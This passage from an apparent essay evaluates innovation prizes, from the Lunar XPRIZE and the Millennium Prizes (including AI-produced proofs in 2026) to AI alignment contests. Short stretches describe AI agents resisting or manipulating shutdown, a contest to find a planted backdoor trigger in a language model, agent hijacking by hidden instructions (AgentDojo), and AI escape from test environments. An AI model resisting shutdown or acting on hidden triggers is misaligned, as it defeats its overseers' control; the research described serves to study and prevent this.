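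Money was probably the biggest obstacle. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit and one of the finalists, spent about $100 million on its mission. The first prize would have covered a fifth of that, less than the quarter to a third that some of Kay's experts recommend. A team with the same costs and a 30% chance of winning could have expected only $6 million from the first prize, so it would have needed another $94 million in value from publicity, learning and later sales to break even. The Ansari teams could hope to sell flights to tourists, but in 2007 there was no market for deliveries to the Moon.

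Several teams kept working on their landers after the prize ended. SpaceIL's lander reached lunar orbit in April 2019 and crashed while trying to land, and XPRIZE gave the team $1 million anyway. The company behind Japan's entry, ispace, crashed landers in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic, a Pittsburgh company that Red Whittaker of Carnegie Mellon founded to enter the contest, dropped out in 2016. It launched a lander in January 2024, but a fuel leak stopped it from reaching the surface.

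In 2018, the year the prize expired, NASA began paying companies to carry its instruments to the Moon. Intuitive Machines, which had not entered the contest, made the first private landing under that programme in February 2024, though its craft tipped over. Firefly Aerospace, which had not entered either, landed upright a year later.

XPRIZE says its teams raised more than $300 million from sponsors, investors and governments, ten times the total purse, although not all of that money was necessarily spent on the contest. The prize seems to have started some companies that later worked for NASA. The prize's sponsors also kept most of their money, as a pull funder expects when nobody succeeds. But the $20 million offer produced no Moon landing in ten years, while NASA, as a customer with a steady budget, got one in about six.

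### The Archon Genomics X Prize

XPRIZE made the opposite mistake with DNA. In October 2006 it offered $10 million to the first team that could sequence 100 human genomes in ten days for no more than $10,000 each. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of its roughly three billion chemical letters. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one genome then cost about $10 million. The rules allowed at most one error per 100,000 letters and required each sequence to cover at least 98% of the genome.

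In 2011 XPRIZE changed the terms. Teams would now have 30 days, but the price limit fell to $1,000 and the permitted error rate to one in a million. The 100 genomes would come from people aged 100 or older, to make the results useful for research on ageing. XPRIZE scheduled the contest for September 2013. Only two teams signed up, one from the sequencing company Ion Torrent and one led by the Harvard geneticist George Church.

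XPRIZE cancelled the contest in August 2013, a few weeks before its start. Diamandis explained that companies could already sequence a genome in a few days for less than $5,000, and that the contest was not driving them. The institute's figures support this. The cost fell from $10 million to $5,000 in seven years, halving roughly every eight months.

Illumina, the leading sequencing company, had sales of about $1.4 billion in 2013. A $10 million prize gave it little reason to change its plans, and it did not enter. Government grants had also been funding work on cheaper sequencing since 2004.

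Nobody had met the target of the sequencing prize when XPRIZE cancelled it. Sequencing had become fast and fairly cheap, but not at one error in a million and not for $1,000. Customers cared mainly about speed and price, so the market was least likely to supply the accuracy without a prize. A narrower prize for accuracy might still have helped. But XPRIZE had put all the requirements into one contest, and when it decided that speed and price no longer needed a prize, it dropped accuracy too. The two registered teams also learned that the sponsor might withdraw at the last moment, which gives future entrants a reason to discount a prize offer.

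### The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance

For the 300th anniversary of the Longitude Act, the British innovation charity Nesta let the public choose the target of a prize. In June 2014, after a BBC television programme presented six problems, viewers voted for antibiotic resistance over others such as dementia and low-carbon flight. Because laboratory tests take days, doctors often prescribe antibiotics that patients do not need, which makes bacteria evolve resistance faster.

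Nesta and the UK government set up a £10 million fund, £8 million of it for the winner. The winning test had to be accurate, cheap and easy to use anywhere in the world, and give a result in about half an hour, while the patient waited. It could detect any infection, provided it was likely to reduce antibiotic misuse. The judges had a lot of discretion over that last condition, as they did over "practicable" in 1714.

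The organisers had planned to finish in 2019 but extended the contest, partly because no entry was good enough. In June 2024 they gave the £8 million to Sysmex Astrego, a Swedish company, for a test for urinary tract infections. The test traps bacteria from a small urine sample in thousands of tiny channels. Some channels contain one of five antibiotics and others contain none, and a camera records which bacteria keep growing. The machine can detect an infection in about 15 minutes and, within 45 minutes, identify an antibiotic that works.

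This is a real advance on sending the sample away and waiting two or three days for the result, and urinary infections are among the most common reasons for prescribing antibiotics. The test shows both whether the patient has a bacterial infection and which drug will treat it. But it cannot be used for coughs and sore throats, for which doctors prescribe many of the antibiotics that patients do not need. It also requires both a machine and a cartridge, which will limit its use in poor countries.

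The winner therefore met a narrower version of the original aim, five years late. Nesta can reasonably call that a success, because the rules never required one test for every infection. Whether the test slows resistance depends on how many clinics buy it and whether doctors then prescribe differently. Like the desert race, the contest also drew on earlier research. The company grew out of work at Uppsala University, where a group developed the method of watching single bacteria and published it in 2017.

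### The Millennium Prize Problems

Mathematics prizes should avoid most of these difficulties, because a theorem does not get cheaper, no customer has to buy it, and people can state exactly what would count as a proof. In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for each of seven famous unsolved problems, with no time limit.

The foundation offered the seven prizes to show the public that mathematics still had important open questions, to encourage work on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. By AI Impacts' adjustment for inflation, $1 million in 2000 was worth $1.7 million in 2022 money, so the fixed prize money had lost about two-fifths of its value by 2022.

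The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a text that its board approved in 2018, makes winning a slow business:

1. A refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute must publish the solution. The institute can relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
2. At least two years must pass after publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution.
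4. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine it.

The institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly, because it says a plausible one could not go unnoticed. It also gives no reasons for its decisions. The wait protects it from paying for a proof with a hidden mistake, which is a danger when proofs run to hundreds of pages.

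The only Millennium Prize awarded so far showed that people can define a prize's target exactly and still not settle who deserves the money. In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers online that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about which three-dimensional shapes count as spheres. He never sent them to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking the argument and filling in details, and in March 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the $1 million prize, which he turned down.

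Perelman told a Russian news agency that he considered the decision unjust. His proof relied on Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing out a shape, which the American mathematician Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing for this purpose. Perelman thought Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Under the present rules, the institute must pay special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights. The institute can mention that work in the citation or include its author in the award.

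Perelman clearly did not need a $1 million incentive. Nobody gave the Clay Mathematics Institute another solution to consider for the next sixteen years, and then AI systems produced solutions to two of the Millennium Prize Problems within three months.

### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. In compact form they are

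∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity of the fluid at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up friction, pressure and the outside force. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. The prize problem is to determine whether a motion that starts out smooth can "blow up", with the speed somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so a blowup would mean the equations stop describing the fluid.

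The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Fefferman wrote in 2000, lets a solver prove any one of four statements (Fefferman 2022, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*).

| Version | What the solver must prove | Where | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A smooth start always leads to smooth motion | Unlimited space | None |
| B | A smooth start always leads to smooth motion | A pattern that repeats in space | None |
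| C | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown | Unlimited space | Allowed |
| D | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown | A pattern that repeats in space | Allowed |

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, getting faster as it shrinks. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it the most important proof an AI model had yet produced, by a significant margin.

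Many specialists were nevertheless disappointed, because the proof depends on the outside force. Rearranging the equation shows why a force makes a breakdown easier to build:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

A mathematician can write down almost any motion of the fluid, put it into the right-hand side of the equation and calculate the force that would produce it. It is hard to keep that force smooth while the speed goes to infinity, because the terms on the right become enormous and have to cancel almost exactly.

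Howlett (2026) describes version C as a loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. Most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without a force designed to make it do so. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem but not the main one. Nine days after the announcement, three other mathematicians showed that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force.

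Diego Córdoba, a mathematician who had worked on breakdowns of this kind, defended the wording to Howlett by pointing out that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. But natural forces such as gravity are not tailored to make a vortex blow up. Fefferman's statement was completely precise and still allowed a solution that many of the people who cared about the problem found uninteresting. This is another case in which a prize's target differed from its purpose, here in the subject where a funder would least expect it.

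Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, soon closed the gap. On 20 November 2026 they released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a breakdown with no outside force. Fefferman allows a force of zero, so their result also falls under C or D, depending on the setting. Unlike OpenAI's result, it shows that the matching statement about smooth motion, A or B, is false.

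### The purse and the credit

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company spent more than the purse and has said it does not intend to claim the prize. In the entry condition, almost all of its benefit came from publicity and a demanding test for a new model.

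The Millennium list still influenced what the agents worked on. OpenAI set them on every open Millennium problem and a few others, then moved most of them to Navier–Stokes once that problem looked promising. The institute had made the seven problems famous, so a company that wanted to impress people knew which ones to attempt. The list redirected research through prestige, much as the agricultural society's medals did, and the $1 million mattered mainly because it added to the problems' fame.

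The dispute over credit began before the proof was public. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. They had proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down under a smooth outside force. Their work built on a programme that Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and began their own attempt.

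The programmer Simon Willison (2026) presents both accounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after information about his work reached it. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had been putting into its coding tool, and says he got no answer. OpenAI also proposed that he write the paper on its result without Alpöge, because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

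OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledged that the pair were first to the Euler result with an outside force. It also wrote that it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

Outsiders cannot settle this, because the evidence is in OpenAI's training records. Both sides accept that a rumour prompted the attempt. In a field where people take years to solve a problem, knowing that someone has nearly solved it is useful but rarely decisive. It is much more useful to a company that can put 10,000 agents on the problem the same afternoon. Researchers who expect this have a stronger reason to keep quiet about promising work, which adds to the secrecy that prizes already encourage.

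The Clay Mathematics Institute will have an awkward decision about who should get the prize. OpenAI solved the official problem first, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger theorem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa pioneered the approach that uses the outside force. The institute's rules let it divide the prize among several solvers and include people who did earlier work. They also let it pay nobody if it cannot decide who deserves the credit.

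### A proof that nobody has read

Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem on the list. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeros of a function that controls how the prime numbers are spread out, and it limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

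√x × log x ÷ 8π,

where log is the natural logarithm. For x = 1 million, the limit is about 550. The formula gives 78,628 primes and the true number is 78,498, so the error is only 130. A computer can check one case like this in a moment, but it takes a proof to cover every x.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs and confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Experts must still check that the theorem in the code is the intended one (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis,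 according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but not yet why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A referee reading 20 pages every working day would take about 50 years to finish it.

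The Clay Mathematics Institute has welcomed both results without promising to pay for either. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, says that the problem has "apparently been settled" and describes the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance, but the institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It acknowledges that the rules date from a time when computer checking was far less developed, but maintains that their principles still hold. Because of the two-year wait, neither prize could be paid before late 2028, even if a journal had published the proofs at once.

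An entrant could object that the institute is adding a condition by requiring people to understand the proof. The rules require only general acceptance, and suggest judging it by journal articles, conferences and awards. When the institute wrote them, it had little reason to distinguish acceptance from understanding, because mathematicians could hardly have accepted a proof of this importance without understanding it. Now they can accept a proof because Lean has verified it, even if nobody understands it, so the institute has to decide whether it meant to require acceptance or understanding.

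Its answer seems reasonable. It offered the prizes to encourage people to develop new ideas, and a proof that nobody can follow has not yet given them any. Waiting also harms OpenAI less than it harmed Harrison, since the company does not want the money. But one original reason for the two-year wait, to let scrutiny reveal mistakes, is now much weaker because Lean can rule out most of them in days. The remaining reason is to allow time to work out the ideas and who deserves credit.

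### Cheap entries and scarce reviewers

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't accept direct submissions, so it avoids having to read hopeless proofs. It considers only proofs that journals and other mathematicians have already accepted. This worked when a serious attempt took a mathematician years, because there were few to check.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of 722 mathematical manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error that also affected dependent papers. The remaining 719 belong to 372 families of related results, so they do not represent 719 separate problems. Some have no Lean version, and OpenAI warns that these may contain errors.

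Nine days later the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a programme to pay mathematicians to evaluate work of this kind. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute $15 million in money and resources, $5 million of it from OpenAI. The programme will support workshops and conferences and help develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted results.

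The sum is fifteen times a Millennium Prize, and it pays for assessing results rather than finding them. It may not cover much of that work. Assessing the 372 families in a single company's catalogue would take about 30 person-years if two experts spent two weeks on each.

A prize could worsen a shortage of expert reviewers. Suppose an AI system can produce a plausible entry for $500, and each entry has a 1% chance of winning $1 million. The expected winnings are $10,000 per entry, and entrants do not pay for the reviews, so they have reason to submit as many entries as the rules allow. If each expert review costs $10,000, the funder will spend an average of $1 million on reviews to find one winner, as much as the prize.

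In mathematics, a funder can shift much of the work of checking entries to the entrants by requiring a proof in Lean. Reviewers then need to read only the theorem's statement to know what the entry has proved. This works only where the target can be written as a formal statement, which isn't possible for most research.

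## Prizes offered for AI alignment research so far

Nobody has written an exact target for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, because researchers disagree about what would count as a solution. One part of the problem is corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) said that nobody had yet defined corrigibility well enough for precise grading criteria, and offered money for better definitions as well as for solutions. In the discussion below the announcement, a researcher with several papers on the subject replied that the technical side was mostly solved, with mathematical proofs, and that the hard part was getting companies to use the methods. Judges who held these two views might have disagreed about whether an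 existing paper deserved the full prize or nothing.

### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who supplied the money, offered $5,000 for good new work on alignment. They set no problem and chose the winners themselves. In two months they received over 40 entries, which they described in *From Announcement* as "much more than we dared to hope for". They tripled the prize money and ran three more rounds. The page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* on LessWrong, the online forum where many entrants posted their work, gives the figures for each round.

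| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Average paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 2017) | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 (early 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 (spring 2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The average payment per entry rose more than fivefold, but the number of entries fell by three-quarters, even though the last round stayed open almost three times as long as the first. The organisers ended the prize in January 2019.

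By the entry condition, having fewer entrants should have attracted people, because each entrant had a better chance of winning. A reader made this argument in a comment on *Announcement* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019) and asked why the organisers didn't run the prize for longer. Slepnev replied that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige mattered more, and that a contest loses prestige as it loses entrants. He also said that the main resource the prize used was the organisers' time.

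Slepnev suggested that novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds and then worn off. A reader thought that the polish of the early winners had discouraged beginners, and had felt this in the second round. It's also possible that many of the first entrants already had half-finished essays, and that the first two rounds used these up. All three explanations fit the table.

A commenter who worked on LessWrong noticed that the winners all seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have enough financial support to give it their full attention. The commenter had not entered, because a winning entry would have taken about a month. Few people with another job would take a month off for a prize of $375 to $2,000.

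Alexander Turner, who had won money in the last two rounds, replied that this was not quite right. Turner had worked on the earlier winning idea in spare time, for five to ten hours a week around coursework and research on designing molecules, and had no research funding during the school year. But Turner had developed the idea for an application to an AI research centre and for a statistics project, so the prize probably did not cause the work.

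Vanessa Kosoy's account is better evidence that the prize made a difference. She won $7,500 in the third round for an essay on her research plans, which Mowshowitz and Slepnev called much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. The prize got her to explain research she was already doing rather than change its direction. Such explanations can be worth paying for in a field where much of the thinking stays in private notes.

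Several readers complained that the prize mostly rewarded work that would have happened anyway. Another defended it, arguing that a prize might need more than a year to change anyone's plans, because the money would go to established researchers at first and others would begin long projects only once they trusted the prize to continue. The organisers ended the prize after fourteen months, so they never found out whether this would have happened.

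### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies alignment theory. In early 2022 it offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on its main research problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief steals the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal calculations may contain the fact that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train a second program, the reporter, to read the first system's internal state and answer questions about it honestly.

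People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. An honest reporter would get all of these right, but so would a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. The two give different answers only in the cases that matter, when the footage has misled the person.

Nobody knew how to solve this in general, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not require a full solution. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already published. If ARC needed a new counterexample to break the method, the entrant won at least $5,000. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or needed a new idea to break. ARC's researchers judged the entries and warned that the rules were not fully precise.

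One winning idea, from Sam Marks, used a series of nearly identical thefts. In each, the thief raises the false picture a little faster, until it goes up between two video frames and the camera misses it. The honest reporter says every time that the diamond has gone. The other reporter switches to saying that the diamond is safe between two almost identical thefts. So a trainer could penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has hardly changed. ARC's counterexample was an AI system that represents the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence is a tiny change in the data but reverses the meaning, so this method could penalise the honest reporter.

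ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. It found counterexamples to all the main families of ideas and did not award the $50,000 prize. Several entries contained something new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had also considered, and it had underestimated how similar the entries would be (Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*). Of the 29 names or teams in its list of prizewinning approaches, 16 appear under the idea of rewarding the reporter when another AI system found its answers useful.

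Large open contests tend to produce this kind of duplication. ARC had tried to limit it. If several people sent in the same idea, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries would also have to deal with that counterexample. But repeated ideas were not entirely a waste, because one of ARC's stated purposes was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and a student can gain some of that understanding by reinventing a known approach and learning why it fails.

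ARC also apologised for "many fuzzy judgment calls" and for slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it had no time to correct its mistakes. Its own research then took another direction. ARC later published a paper on how to estimate a quantity when nobody can prove its value, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK.

### Inverse scaling and SafeBench

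Some organisers asked for entries that a computer could score. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so an exception might reveal that training was teaching them something harmful.

Entrants submitted sets of test questions, and the organisers ran these on models of increasing size. They also used models that entrants could not try, much as Netflix hid half of its ratings. Judges then decided how important the remaining tasks were. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won.

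All 11 winning tasks received third prizes, worth $5,000 each. The organisers awarded none of the five second prizes and withheld the $100,000 grand prize because they had not found a major, lasting problem that would deserve it (*Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*). Many of the winning tasks were easy for people. In one type, a model had to repeat or complete a well-known phrase with a word changed. Larger models had memorised the original phrase more thoroughly and were more likely to give it instead.

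Some of the trends did not last. In one winning task, a model had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, but the examples in the question encouraged it to consider only whether the bet had paid off. Larger models did worse, but in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the trend. The task had met the prize's target because performance fell with size among the models of 2022, but the problem did not keep growing in larger models. The results were still useful as a warning against extending a trend beyond the models that produced it.

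SafeBench, which the Center for AI Safety ran from 2024 to 2025, offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models). Its winners included Cybench, which measures how well models can break into computer systems, and AgentDojo, which tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. AI developers and government institutes have since used both, which gives SafeBench a better record of use than the other alignment contests. But academic groups built these benchmarks and published them at leading conferences, so they had good reason to do the work without a prize.

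### The AI Alignment Awards and its judges

The AI Alignment Awards, which opened in November 2022, offered prizes for research on two problems. One was how to stop an AI system from learning a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it afterwards. The other was how to make sure that people can shut down a powerful system. Prizes went up to $100,000, though the organisers expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

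The organisers mainly wanted to attract newcomers, so they asked for only 500 words and let entrants attach more. Junior researchers screened the entries and passed the best to senior judges. At launch, readers found that the official rules gave a different length limit, deadline and judges from the website, because the organisers had posted an old version of the rules.

There were 118 entries. Seven won final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and a few more received $1,000, for a total of about $66,000. The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, the more useful an AI agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent people from pressing its off switch or to make them press it. Thornley proposed dropping one of the assumptions and training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down.

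An entry could win without solving the problem it addressed. John Wentworth, one of the senior judges, wrote that another winning proposal was not particularly promising, but praised its unusually strong grasp of part of the problem. Judging this way is sensible for finding talented newcomers, but it makes it hard for entrants to know what to aim for.

The choice of judges drew the most criticism. All four named at the launch came from the small group of researchers who had written about these problems. One machine-learning researcher skimmed their publication records and counted a single first-author paper at a top conference among them. He thought colleagues would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but could not find one senior scientist to take its ideas seriously. Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that large sums, subjective criteria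 and a panel from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, though he expected the judging to be fair. A third critic associated two of the judges with the belief that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest ideas.

The organisers replied in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* that they had picked judges who had thought seriously about the two problems, that few such people existed, and that established researchers were not their main audience. This is a reasonable defence of their choice of judges, since a famous professor who has never thought about shutdown might judge the entries badly. But the critics worried that the panel would put people off entering, and the number of entries doesn't show how many stayed away.

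One prize did go to established researchers. A team that included Ethan Perez won $6,000 for a paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. The team produced 154 sets of tests and found new cases in which larger models did worse. Perez had advised the contest, so the organisers paid only the other three members. The prospect of $6,000 is unlikely to have prompted a full research paper.

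### The top prizes nobody won

The three contests that opened in 2022 all kept their largest prizes.

| Contest | Entries | Largest prize offered | Largest prize paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | $100,000 | $16,000 | about $66,000 |

The funders saved the money, but an entrant who read only the headline could have badly overestimated the likely reward. The average payment per entry was about $1,400 for ELK and less than $600 for the other two. Someone who expected to spend a week on an entry would have needed a reason besides the money, such as curiosity or the hope of a job.

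In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest that paid for the best essays challenging its views on AI risk. It lists two first prizes of $50,000. But one of the organisers told a reader that he would not interpret the winning essays as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton" (*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). A contest that rewards the best entries will always have a winner, even if the funder learns little from it.

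Some people have won prizes in more than one contest. Abram Demski won money in the AI Alignment Prize and again for ELK, and Thane Ruthenis won for ELK and then in the AI Alignment Awards. Repeat wins could mean that an early prize persuaded someone to stay in the field, or only that few people were doing this kind of work. Demski was already writing about alignment when he first won, so his case is little evidence for the first explanation. Ruthenis's case might be stronger evidence, but two wins in two years do not show why someone stayed.

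### Prizes in 2026

The newest prizes for alignment research reward work that is already finished. In 2026 Peter McCluskey, a long-standing donor to alignment work, started the Corrigibility Research Fund with at least $200,000 for the year, about half for grants and half for prizes. Its manager, Max Harms, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment since the 2000s. Researchers do not need to apply for the prizes. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) argues that finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, and that a prize can encourage many people to think about a subject while paying only a few of them.

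Harms paid $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, in total to about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). Harms was the only judge, described the awards as more ad hoc than they should be, and asked readers not to take the exact amounts too seriously. The fund's rules exclude Harms's family and everyone at MIRI. Harms also passed over the best-known researchers in the field, including Christiano and two of the judges of the AI Alignment Awards, to favour people who had not already "made it".

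The largest award, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a method of making almost any goal corrigible. An AI agent that expects people to change its goal may have a reason to resist, because it would pursue its old goal less well under the new one. Hudson's agent rates its options by the reward it would expect if it could block the change at no cost, so it gains nothing by resisting. The paper, *Corrigibility Transformation*, also appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026.

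Hudson released the paper in 2025, before the fund existed, so the prize cannot have caused it. A retroactive prize can affect only later work, and only if researchers expect more such prizes. Harms hopes to make the prizes "regular, predictable, and large", and planned to give out more than $60,000 in December. But the fund has not secured money beyond 2026, so a researcher deciding in October whether to spend a year on corrigibility could not count on a prize at the end.

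In the same year the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a contest to find a hidden trigger in a language model, meaning a particular input that makes an otherwise normal model behave differently. The organisers had planted the trigger, so contestants knew it existed, and anyone who found it could demonstrate it. If a model had picked up dangerous behaviour by accident, nobody would know in advance whether there was anything to find. A search method that won the contest might therefore still be hard to trust when it found nothing in such a model.

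A much bigger prize, announced in October 2026, is for inspection instead of research. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) reports that the philanthropic organisation SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get leading AI laboratories to help check one another's safety before they release a system. The risks to be checked include theft of a model and an AI system escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype, is giving at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more, at one dollar for every two from other funders, which could bring the total to $20 million.

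An independent body with expertise in auditing AI starts and supervises each inspection. A rival laboratory works for that body as a contractor, providing experts and computing power, and the laboratory under inspection has to agree. A rival's engineers know where to look, but a company will be especially reluctant to let them near its unreleased models, and $20 million is a small sum to a leading laboratory. The independent body will have to persuade both companies that they gain something else, such as public trust or better security at a competitor whose mistakes could harm everyone. It will be easy to verify that an inspection has taken place, but much harder to tell whether it was thorough.

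Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, on a related subject, is still open. It offers $20,000 for the best work on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of May 2027.

### How prizes compare with grants

The AI Alignment Prize, the three contests of 2022, SafeBench and the corrigibility prizes have together paid about $780,000 since 2017. Grant funding is much larger. The Alignment Project, a programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, more than forty times as much. A single grant to the organisation Resolution was worth $160 million, around two hundred times as much. Even SFC's minimum payout of $5 million would be more than six times the total paid by these research prizes.

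The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round and funded 60 of them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its grants have reached people whom the prizes mostly did not, as one would expect from Myers' estimates of what it costs to move a scientist to a new topic. An established professor can hire people with a grant, but can do little with a small chance of $20,000. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, prominent economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour, will apply that work to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford University, is working with a colleague on making the results of AI training easier to predict.

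The Corrigibility Research Fund offers a closer comparison, because one person chose both the grants and the prizes, on one subject and in one year. Over 100 people applied for grants in the first round, asking for about $2.5 million in total. Harms gave eight grants totalling $132,000 (*Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*). They included $20,000 for the founder of a robotics company who was changing careers, and $1,500 for a physician who wanted to run a small study of simulated cases in which an AI system overrides a person's decision or a limit on its own behaviour. Neither project could have won a retroactive prize, since neither had yet produced anything. Hudson received both a $14,000 prize for the finished paper and a $20,000 grant for a new research group.

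The grants may look better partly because they are newer and their results are not yet known. Harms expects that some grantees will deliver little, and that some of the most promising may end up working on making AI more capable. A prize would not have paid for the failures. But unsuccessful grant applicants lose less than losing contest entrants, because the fund asks for no more than a few hours' work on an application, while the entrants have already done the research.

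None of these figures shows how much alignment research the prizes caused. The organisers reported the entries they received and the prizes they paid, but they did not compare their entrants with similar people who never heard of the contest. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the AI Alignment Prize within a month, but a reader who later looked for the article could not find it. The best evidence about what would have happened without the prize is a few comments from 2019. Kosoy thought the prize had made a difference, while another reader had considered writing something for it but didn't.

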